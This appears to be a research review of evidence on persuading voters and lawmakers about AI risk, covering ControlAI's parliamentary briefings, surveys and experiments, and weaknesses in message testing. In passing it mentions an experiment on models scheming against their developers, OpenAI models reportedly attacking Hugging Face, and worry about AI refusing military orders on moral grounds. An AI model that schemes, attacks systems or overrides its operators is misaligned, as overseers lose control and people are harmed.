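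Cues can also unite voters. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, calling it bipartisan and naming its sponsors, Republican senator Chuck Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons. Support was 70% among Republicans and 68% among Democrats. The two names may have reassured both sides, or voters may just like protecting whistleblowers.

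## What is known about persuading lawmakers

Researchers know far less about persuading lawmakers than about persuading voters. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned legislators to different messages about AI risk and compared what they did next. The available studies on AI lack a comparison group, and those that have one are about other subjects.

| Evidence | Subject | Comparison group | What it records |
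|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of officials | AI | None | Officials' opinions, or their guesses about colleagues |
| Campaigners' accounts of briefings | AI risk | None | Who signed a statement |
| Field experiments on legislators | Veterans, education, public spending, COVID-19 | Yes | Public support, votes or choice of words |

The field experiments are the best evidence that a message can change what legislators do. The briefings show which statements about extinction some lawmakers will publicly endorse, but not why they endorse them. The surveys are the weakest evidence about persuasion because they didn't test any message on the officials who answered.

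### Surveys of officials

Local politicians in the United States became much more supportive of regulating AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

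The 18-point rise is far larger than the effect of the pessimistic speech about jobs that Battiston and colleagues tested on the public. But the survey can't show what caused it. Officials had seen ChatGPT, heavy news coverage and, in some cases, the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which came out during the second round. The results are also more than three years old, and 57% of the officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. However, 52% did not feel well enough informed to make such decisions, which suggests an opportunity for campaigners.

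A newer survey, Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), reports that 102 British members of Parliament (MPs) read six arguments against increasing the use of AI and chose the one they thought would most persuade MPs.

| Argument | MPs who chose it |
|---|---|
| AI helps fraudsters, child abusers and hostile states | 31% |
| AI is outpacing regulation and may do large-scale or irreversible harm | 29% |
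| Many middle-income jobs will disappear | 17% |
| AI threatens artists, writers and musicians | 10% |
| AI uses too much electricity and other resources | 8% |
| AI brings surveillance and bias | 5% |

Teneo combines the top two arguments as "safety and security" and concludes that this worries politicians more than jobs do. The combined figure supports this, but a campaigner who warns about catastrophe can cite only the 29% figure, and even that argument doesn't mention extinction. Labour MPs chose jobs more often than Conservatives did, though only 21 Conservatives took part.

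The MPs were also guessing about their colleagues, and nobody ran a randomised test of the messages on MPs. Teneo did run one on the public, and it showed that a message can seem persuasive without changing minds. The firm randomly assigned 2,004 people to read one of five arguments in favour of AI or nothing. Readers found the assurance that AI can be developed safely believable and relevant, but 45% of them supported greater use of AI, the same as in the control group. The argument that AI would improve public services raised support to 56%.

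Teneo, a consultancy, reports that fewer than 2% of technology professionals could identify more than half of the most persuasive arguments. Teneo has a commercial interest in this result because it sells companies advice on how to persuade the public and politicians, including help finding those arguments.

### ControlAI's briefings

The fullest account of how lawmakers respond to warnings about extinction comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes 140 introductory briefings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 42% involved MPs, 35% involved members of the House of Lords, and the rest involved members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The lawmaker attended 126 of the briefings, and only staff attended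 the other 14.

ControlAI asks lawmakers to support a short statement. It begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then says that specialised AI brings benefits but superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It also calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

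MPs and staffers who were first shown ControlAI's statement said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 lawmakers had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7% of the 650 MPs had signed.

The extinction frame did much worse with the public, coming last in both the American message ranking and the British trial. The results don't necessarily conflict. A person in a MaxDiff test reads a sentence or two, while a lawmaker gets a 45-minute conversation and can ask questions. ControlAI also never offered lawmakers a choice of frames, so perhaps many more would have signed a statement about fraud.

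ControlAI's staff believe it works to cite the signatories of the 2023 statement. García Martínez explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that when a campaigner simply asserts that AI could cause extinction, lawmakers ask "How so?" and the campaigner has little authority to answer. Staff instead hand over the list of names and point out the leading scientists and the heads of AI companies. If a lawmaker replies that the companies are hyping their products, staff mention that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak out and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to do so. Company heads did not convince the conservatives in Engagious' first focus groups, but ControlAI always presents these executives alongside the scientists.

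Staff also bring polls and press cuttings to show that voters care. They compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must meet safety standards before use. They avoid jargon because over 80% of the lawmakers they met were only somewhat familiar with AI. They try to give each lawmaker a phrase to repeat to others, such as "AI is grown, not built".

One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what to do about the problem. Since then, García Martínez has brought up practical steps earlier in the conversation. This fits research on fear appeals, which suggests that frightened people need a remedy they believe in. Party affiliation seemed to matter less than personal background, such as experience in computer science or a child who works in technology.

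### Why the signatures don't show what worked

ControlAI used all these techniques together, so nobody can tell which mattered. It was also persistent. García Martínez recommends "relentlessly" following up unanswered emails and ending each meeting by asking for introductions to colleagues. Some lawmakers might have signed any reasonable statement from a polite group that kept in touch.

The lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the invitation. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met had signed on to its campaign. A year later, lgonza put the rate at about 48.5%, excluding people who supported the campaign before their meeting. Better briefings may explain the rise, but later lawmakers may also have arrived partly persuaded. García Martínez reports that after the first 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing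 colleagues and signing felt less risky.

If the 48.5% signing rate applies to all of the roughly 160 meetings that lgonza counts, about 78 people signed after a briefing and nearly 50 signed without one. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated 5 to 10 signatures. García Martínez also credits outside events, including the scandal over AI-made sexualised images.

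A lawmaker risks little by signing. The statement's first sentence only reports what other people have said, and its last repeats a government promise, so a member of the governing party can sign without opposing official policy. A signature also doesn't bind anyone to a later vote. According to lgonza, when ControlAI began its campaign, the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI was Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. Lieu had declared himself "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. A year later, according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on it. He said he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop.

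Some of ControlAI's supporters have gone further than signing. In March 2026, MPs from three parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems shut down in an emergency. One of the supporters drafted it with ControlAI's help. The House of Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza wrote.

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 signatures a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45, and the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, gained 87 in roughly its first year. The comparison suggests that ControlAI is good at collecting signatures, but it doesn't show that warning of extinction helped, and the campaigns asked for different things in different political climates. The comparison's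 writers declare a conflict of interest, as they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded.

ControlAI could test its message by tossing a coin before each briefing to decide whether to open with extinction or with fraud and national security. With 70 briefings of each kind and about half the lawmakers signing, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 17 percentage points. A test in a single parliament would therefore detect only very large differences between messages.

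Accounts from other countries have the same weakness. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that one of them held in Washington in May and June 2023, without a comparison group. lgonza reports that ControlAI's staff had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices by the spring of 2026. But ControlAI has also helped people send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials. If a member of Congress who received both a briefing and hundreds of emails backs a ban on superintelligence, either could be the reason.

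### Demonstrations and incidents

Most lawmakers have seen only unimpressive uses of AI. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". ControlAI therefore recommends showing them a video, less than two minutes long, in which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, explains an experiment on whether models will scheme against their developers. García Martínez thinks such concrete examples help, but doesn't compare briefings that included the video with briefings that didn't.

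Real incidents can also give lawmakers a reason to act. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the Republican senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sides with the Democrats, was reportedly planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and arranged a briefing for members of both parties, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But both men were already critics of the industry, so their responses don't show that an incident can persuade a senator who wasn't already worried.

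A warning can also leave each lawmaker thinking about a different danger. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a congressional subcommittee's discussion in April. One member worried about federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data, another about fake pornography, and another about AI refusing on moral grounds to let the American military use lethal force. Members who are equally alarmed may still want different laws.

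### Experiments on other issues

The closest thing to a test of messengers on lawmakers is an experiment on bills to help military veterans, reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023). The researchers randomly assigned 81 participating legislators in a Southern state to receive a private briefing from a disabled veteran who campaigned in the legislature, the same information from a member of the legislature's own staff, or no briefing. Each briefing covered four of 16 bills. The researchers then counted how often legislators publicly backed a bill by cosponsoring it.

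| Who gave the briefing | Bills cosponsored |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% |
| Campaigner | 13.5% |
| Legislative staffer | 26.7% |

Camp and colleagues estimate that the staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 points. The unadjusted difference was more than 10 points, but the bills the staffer covered happened to be more popular. The campaigner had no detectable effect. In three other experiments, in a Northern state, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators and asked them to tweet in support of education funding. In the first two, about 200 legislators got the request, and adding research to it made no difference. In the third, the lobbyist emailed 96 legislators and did not email 100 others, and nobody in either group tweeted.

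These results suggest that legislators discount information from people who want something from them. A briefing from a parliament's own researchers might therefore achieve more than one from ControlAI. However, the staffer's group had only 29 legislators and the campaigner's only 24. Each group also had a single messenger, so the difference may partly reflect the two messengers' personalities. Legislators are also familiar with veterans' bills, whereas those who know almost nothing about AI may have more to learn from an outsider.

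Camp and colleagues also summarise two other experiments. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee didn't make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have. In the other, lobbying staffers increased their legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner instead of talking in the capitol building. This partly supports García Martínez's advice to have a coffee with an MP even when time is short.

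Telling legislators what their own voters think can strongly affect how they vote. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals in 2008 and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results from their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion.

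Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the experiment and found signs that legislators had shared the results, so the true effect may have been about twice as large as first reported. If seeing the results changed a legislator's chance of following local opinion by 20 points, and hearing about them from a colleague changed it by 10, then comparing the half who saw the results with the half who only heard about them would show an effect of only 10 points. Any trial of AI messages within one parliament would have the same problem, because ControlAI's supporters evidently talk to their colleagues.

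In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) used surveys of 3,765 politicians on nine issues and found that state legislators in both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. If legislators similarly underestimate support for AI rules, a local poll could change votes. But the New Mexico survey gave each legislator figures for his or her own district during a special session on spending, whereas most AI polls are national, and a legislator can easily assume that the district is different. Industry lobbyists can also commission polls.

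Sending lawmakers research changes at least how they talk. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,034 American state legislators on health committees to receive up to 75 emails with short research summaries during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. A control group of 1,016 received none. Legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more social media posts that used the language of research about COVID-19 than the control group did. But legislators can cite more research without changing how they vote, and few subjects have been as urgent as the pandemic was in 2020, so emails about AI might have less effect. The trial does show that there are enough state legislators to test messages about AI properly.

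### From public message to law

Campaigns that can't persuade lawmakers directly hope that voters will. For that to work, a message has to change what people think, make the issue matter to them and convince politicians that ignoring it will cost votes. Politicians then have to turn that worry into a law. The pressure on a politician who opposes a popular rule depends on two numbers:

votes at risk = (share of voters who support the rule) × (share of those who would switch their vote over it)

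Suppose 80% of voters want safety tests for AI, and 2% of those voters would abandon a politician who opposed the tests. That politician would lose 1.6% of the vote. A message that raised support to 90% would increase the loss to only 1.8%, while one that left support unchanged but doubled the share who would switch would increase it to 3.2%. If the politician expects to lose 2.5% of the vote to AI industry attack adverts for backing the tests, only the second message makes backing them the safer choice. Because support for AI rules is already so high, campaigns have more to gain from making the issue matter more to voters than from raising support further.

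Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion matters to policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined nearly 1,800 proposed policy changes in the United States over about two decades. Once they accounted for what rich people and organised interest groups wanted, average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on which changes happened. But rich and average Americans often want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. The study also pools issues that voters barely noticed with those they cared about.

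In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion in each state with its laws on 39 policies and found that the law matched the majority's view only about half the time. The match was better on more salient issues. This supports the idea that AI rules will follow public opinion more closely if voters come to care about them. But the finding is a correlation, and politicians' arguments over an issue can themselves make voters notice it.

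Politicians seem to have a lot of freedom on issues that voters pay little attention to. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler had American state legislators send constituents letters with randomly assigned content, some of which stated positions their voters disagreed with. Voters did not think worse of those legislators and often adopted their positions. A lawmaker could therefore probably either back or oppose strict AI rules without losing support.

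Before the November 2026 elections in the United States, politicians saw electoral danger on both sides of the AI issue. According to García Martínez, technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million against politicians they considered unhelpful to AI. In Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), an adviser to a progressive member of Congress said many Democrats saw AI and living costs as winning issues, while a staffer saw "equal political risk" in simply condemning data centres. In September, Wilkins argued in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (2026) that both parties were afraid to oppose the industry despite public opinion.

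Wilkins cites a poll in which 62% of Americans said they would stop developing AI if they were building it and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. That is weak evidence of how many would change their vote. In Toscano and Stone's survey, promising to hold AI companies liable for harming children helped candidates, but a politician weighing that benefit against millions of dollars in adverts has to guess how many voters would actually switch.

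A politician who fears voters more than the industry may still be unable to get a law passed. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) notes that Congress has repeatedly stalled on technology issues, including privacy and social media. In Britain, ministers set most of the legislative agenda, and ControlAI has mainly reached parliamentarians outside the government. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI.

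## Where the methods fall short

Campaigns trying to influence lawmakers through voters have to choose their messages based on tests on the public. Most of those tests share a few weaknesses, and researchers have measured how much some of these weaknesses matter.

### Ratings and predictions

The easiest way to choose between messages is to ask people which they find more convincing, as in MaxDiff surveys. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages with both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance.

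The higher-rated of two messages can have the smaller average effect, even when people who rate a message highly also tend to change their views more. Defenders of ratings point to that tendency, but it doesn't help a campaign choose a message. Suppose two people rate message A at 6 and 8 out of 10, and it raises their concern by 1 and 3 points. Two others rate message B at 5 and 7, and it raises their concern by 2 and 4 points. For each message, the person who gave the higher rating changed more. But message A has the higher average rating (7 against 6), and message B has the larger average effect (3 points against 2).

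Ratings predict persuasion better when the messages differ widely in strength. For *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022) had people in Britain compare pairs of arguments, drawn from 336 about 12 policies, and pick the more persuasive one. They then showed new participants either the arguments rated strongest for a policy with those rated weakest against it, or the reverse. Support for all 12 policies was higher among participants who saw the strongest arguments in favor, by up to 19 percentage points.

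The pairs in O'Keefe's review were probably much closer together. If so, the gap between jobs and extinction in the American ranking of AI harms is more reliable than the order of the themes between them. But Blumenau and Lauderdale's participants compared arguments about one policy at a time, and people may judge differently when they compare different harms.

A well-rated message may be no better than an ordinary one. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes tests of four COVID-19 messages after two rounds of ratings. All four made people more willing to follow health guidance than no message did, but none consistently beat a standard public health message.

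Professional judgement is a poor substitute for testing. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), researchers measured the effects of 172 campaign messages on 23,167 people, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results. Both groups did barely better than chance, and experience didn't help the practitioners. Behavioural scientists may be no better. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, found that 640 of them predicted no more accurately than simple rules such as assuming that nothing has an effect.

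Experts did better in other studies. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages more accurately than laypeople did, though all three groups overestimated the effects. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive* found that practitioners were better at identifying the most effective interventions, while academics were better at identifying the least effective. A campaign could reasonably use experts to discard weak drafts, but it shouldn't rely on them to choose the best one.

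### One text per frame

If a study uses one text about jobs and one about extinction, it can't show whether people responded to the subject or to the writing, and the writing can matter more. Blumenau and Lauderdale tested 14 types of argument, such as appeals to authority and attacks on an opponent's character. Arguments of the same type differed in persuasiveness much more than the type averages did. Appeals to authority were among the strongest types on average, yet some were among the weakest arguments in the test.

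O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, combined 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face. The better option's typical advantage was a correlation of about 0.10, or about 0.2 standard deviations. They also calculated a prediction interval for each choice, the range where the next study's result would probably fall. The table shows seven choices that matter for messages about AI risk.

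| Choice | Average advantage of the first option | Likely range in the next study |
|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak threat | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Remedy that works well or poorly | 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.50 |
| Action the audience can or can't easily take | 0.20 | −0.14 to 0.50 |
| Specific or general recommendation | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.35 |
| Story or no story | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Identifiable or unidentifiable victim | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.27 |
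| Intense or mild language | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.23 |

All seven ranges include negative values, so the option that does better on average could easily do worse in the next study. The same was true of 28 of the 30 choices. Results were only slightly more consistent within particular audiences or kinds of content. The averages offer some support for giving people a credible remedy, but one experiment can't settle whether strongly alarming messages about AI work.

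It is just as hard to predict which political advertisements will persuade people. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments on 617 advertisements for Democratic candidates in 2018 and 2020. None of the messenger types they examined (politicians, women, Republicans, health-care workers and ordinary people) consistently predicted how persuasive an ad was across the elections, and neither did an ad's tone or use of anger. The ads differed in many other ways, so the messenger may still matter, but the results are a reason to distrust any general rule about who should deliver a message.

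The usual margin of error covers only the chance involved in picking people, so it doesn't allow for any of this. Clifford and Rainey, in *The Limits of Single-Topic Experiments*, calculate that in a representative case, a study of one topic may report a range only half as wide as it needs to be to cover the typical effect across topics. If a study finds that a message raises support by 6 points, plus or minus 4, the margin for a general claim might be plus or minus 8, and the typical effect could be zero.

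Testing more people doesn't solve this problem, but testing more texts does:

uncertainty from wording = spread of effects between texts ÷ √(number of texts)

Suppose the effects of different texts about job loss have a standard deviation of 2 points. If a study uses only one text, its estimate of the average effect of such texts will typically be off by 2 points, however many people take part. The typical error falls to about 1.2 points with three texts, the number Trippenbach and colleagues used for each theme, and to 0.7 with eight.

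### Asking people whether they changed

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a 2025 pilot study in which 79% of 100 Americans said a short text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Wilson concludes that concern about AI is easy to influence. But 20 of the participants were friends and family, there was no control group, and nobody answered any questions before reading the text.

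Participants instead judged how their own concern had changed. They could answer that they were less concerned, unchanged, or slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Because three of the five answers indicated more concern, people answering at random would have reported an increase 60% of the time. Someone who was already worried might also choose "more concerned" just to agree with the text.

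Even if every answer was accurate, the 79% doesn't show how far opinion moved. If 79 people out of 100 each moved by one point on a 100-point scale and the rest didn't move, the average change would be less than a point. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured change directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by asking 1,601 Americans about a policy before and after they read an argument for it. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100.

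Wilson also compared four texts. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, and an explanation of why AI might take its goals too literally scored lowest. Each text had only 25 readers, so the differences could easily be due to chance, as Wilson acknowledges.

Some researchers avoid asking the same question twice because they worry that people will stick to their first answer. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* reports strong evidence that asking twice is sound, even in very short surveys.

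### One reading and no reply

In most message experiments, participants have to read a single message once and hear nothing from the other side. The effects can also fade quickly. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the differences between people who had read different speeches about AI and jobs were gone two months later.

In experiments published in 2010, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people competing messages days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had worn off, though those who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it. A message that does best in a test in spring may therefore have little effect if the AI industry advertises heavily in October.

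*Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of research on support for such policies, found that evidence of a policy failing reduces support about as much as evidence of it working increases it. An equally good opposing argument, such as a claim that safety tests don't catch dangerous AI models, might therefore cancel out much of a campaign's effect. According to the review, existing studies can't show how large these effects are when people hear many competing messages at once.

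Anat Shenker-Osorio, who advises progressive campaigns on messaging, argues more broadly in Weekend Reading that tests ignore whether anyone would notice a message, remember it or repeat it to friends. In her view, the winners tend to be sensible arguments that sound good to someone paid to listen but that most people would scroll past. She also thinks some messages work only through repetition, such as the attack on John Kerry's war record in the 2004 presidential election, which tested badly at first but later damaged him. She uses trials herself, but only to improve how she makes an argument.

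The Kerry example is weaker than it looks, because nobody has counted the attacks that tested badly, ran constantly and still failed. In experiments from 2007, Chong and Druckman also found that a frame's quality mattered more than how often people heard it.

Hewitt and colleagues argue for testing ads in trials. They found that the average ad moved voters by between 0.8 and 2.3 points immediately after viewing, depending on the election, and that ads were commonly 50% better or worse than average. They accept that the effects would be much smaller outside a survey. But if all effects shrink in proportion, the best ad in the test would still be the best on television, and they estimate that a campaign should spend more than 10% of its media budget on finding it. Three of the researchers work for Swayable, the company that ran the tests.

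The main disagreement is over the assumption that effects shrink in proportion outside surveys. If a calm argument loses nearly all its effect because people ignore it, and a shocking one loses only half, a trial could pick the wrong one. The archive can't settle the matter because it has no results from settings other than surveys. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* supports trials on a related point. Across 317 studies, the relative effectiveness of messages was much the same whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This suggests that a survey can often predict which message will make people act, provided they notice it.

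### How many people a test needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using the standard 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of people they need is roughly:

people per group = 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

When about half the public supports a law, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 5 points. Detecting an effect that small takes 1,600 people per group (16 ÷ 0.1²), so a test of five messengers and a control group needs about 9,600.

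That is enough to compare each messenger with the control group, but the messengers will probably differ less from each other. If a scientist raises support by 5 points and an executive by 2.5, the difference between them is 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting that difference takes 6,400 people per group, or 38,400 across all six.

Differences between parties are just as hard to detect. If half the participants are Republicans and half are Democrats, each party's treatment effect is based on half as many people, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one effect from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall effect. A study therefore needs four times as many people to detect a party difference as large as the main effect, and 16 times as many if the difference is half as large.

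Groups of people probably differ only slightly in how they respond. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared 27 experiments with their replications and found that different kinds of people mostly responded to treatments in similar ways. Hewitt and colleagues found similar average effects for men and women, and somewhat larger effects for independents than for party supporters.

Many studies of AI messages have about 1,000 participants. The table shows the smallest effect a study of that size can reliably detect, assuming about half of people support the policy to begin with.

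| What 1,000 people are used for | People per group | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| One message and a control group | 500 | 9 points |
| Five messages and a control group | 167 | 15 points |
| Party difference in the effect of one message | 250 from each party | 18 points |

The pessimistic speech that Battiston and colleagues tested raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 points. A study with 500 people in each group would miss an effect of that size about four times in ten.

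Small studies also overestimate the effects they do find. With 500 people per group, a difference has to reach about 6 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 3 points, any significant result in the right direction will be at least twice the true effect. A sample of 1,000 people is enough for an opinion poll, or for a MaxDiff test in which each person judges dozens of messages, but it is rarely enough to measure how much a message about AI changes people's views.

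Asking people's views beforehand makes a study much more efficient, because researchers can then ignore most of the differences that existed before anyone read anything. The number of people needed falls to:

people per group = 16 × (1 − r²) ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Here r is the correlation between people's first and second answers. If it is 0.8, the 1,600 people per group become 576.

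### Missing results

A sponsor that runs many tests can mislead people by publishing only the best result. Suppose a firm tests 20 messages that have no effect, with 500 readers for each and a control group of 500. By luck alone, the best message will appear to raise support by about 4 points on average.

Published academic research has the same problem, as Schindler and colleagues' corrections to the research on reminders of death showed.

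Hewitt and colleagues avoided selective publication by getting every relevant test that Swayable had run, along with permission to publish whatever they found. They point out that campaigns may hide failures out of embarrassment and hide successes to keep them from opponents. No comparable archive exists for messages about AI. Blue Rose Research and Engagious have published selected results, and outsiders can't tell how many other messages they tried.

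Companies that sell tests also have an interest in how people interpret this research. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* cites practitioners' poor predictions as proof that testing is crucial. That finding supports testing, but it doesn't show that any particular company's tests are accurate.

### Paid and simulated participants

People who join paid survey panels are not typical of the public, but a panel will still give roughly the right average effect of a message if different kinds of people respond to it alike, as Coppock and colleagues found. An unrepresentative panel can, however, give a badly wrong estimate of the share of people who hold a view.

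Coppock and colleagues' research also predates chatbots that can fill in a questionnaire convincingly. Hewitt and colleagues removed spam, duplicate responses and people who failed an attention check, but these checks may not catch a participant who lets a chatbot answer. Online panels may also be poorly suited to studying views on AI if people who earn money on a computer use AI more than others or worry more about being replaced by it.

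Some campaigners now use simulated people instead of human participants at the first stage of testing. One service, Safe to Say, simulates journalists, policy staff and members of the public, who first decide whether they would read a message at all. It also simulates a message passing from person to person. In one example, a complaint that AI companies had spent $175 million on elections became, after three retellings, a vague wish to stop technology companies donating to campaigns.

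These simulations address Shenker-Osorio's point that a message has to be noticed and repeated, which most trials don't test. But the description includes no evidence that real people would ignore or garble the same messages. A language model learns from human writing, which includes much conventional wisdom about what conservatives or journalists dislike. If professionals who share that wisdom barely beat chance, a model that repeats it may do no better.

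Researchers could check the accuracy of simulated audiences by using them to predict the results of experiments on real people. The experiments would have to be unpublished, since a model's training data might include published results. Until someone does this, simulations are best used for catching obvious mistakes.

### Results that go out of date

In the research on COVID-19 messages, one message made people more willing to follow health guidance than the standard message did. When the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later, the advantage had disappeared. The first result may have been a fluke, or people may have made up their minds about the pandemic in the meantime.

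Hewitt and colleagues saw a similar change over a longer period. Features associated with more persuasive ads in the 2018 elections often failed to predict which ads worked in 2020. Both main rankings of AI harms predate the Hugging Face incident, and nobody has repeated either test to see whether extinction would still rank last.

### A study that would compare messengers and frames

The study by Gallegos and colleagues is a good model for testing messengers. All participants assigned to a policy read the same text. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The researchers used four policies so that the result wouldn't depend on one subject. Afterwards they checked whether people believed the label, and around nine in ten did. The text was about 1 point less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one, a difference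 that could easily be due to chance.

A study of AI risk could extend this design to compare five messengers and five frames at once:

1. People who favour each frame write eight texts for it, so that no frame suffers from having its opponents as authors. All 40 texts end by asking for the same law, such as independent safety tests for the most powerful models.
2. The researchers randomly assign 8,000 people to one text and one named messenger, and another 1,600 to read something unrelated.
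3. Everyone answers the same questions before and after about belief in the risk, concern, support for the law and how much the issue matters to their vote. They can also sign a real petition, and the researchers can link each signature to the message that person read.
4. A randomly chosen half then read a reply from an opponent of the law, before they answer the second set of questions.
5. The researchers contact everyone again a month later.

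Each reader counts toward both comparisons, so there are 1,600 readers for each messenger and 1,600 for each frame. If readers' first and second answers correlate at 0.8, the study can detect differences of about 3 points between two messengers, and party differences of about 6 points. Comparisons between frames are slightly less precise because the texts differ. Some combinations may be hard to believe, such as a pastor explaining how a model hides its goals, so the researchers should ask readers whether they believed the messenger wrote the text.

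The researchers should register their plans, publish every result and take no money from anyone who could block publication. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of testing an ad at $2.50 per participant. At that price, surveying 9,600 people would cost $24,000, though a longer survey with a second round would cost more.

Such a study would still require participants to read the messages. To find out what people notice on their own, researchers could run the best few messages as advertisements in randomly chosen areas and count the emails that residents send to their representatives. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, describe field experiments that test many treatments at once, which would let several campaigns share the cost. Repeating the survey with the same 40 texts after the next major incident would show which results had lasted.
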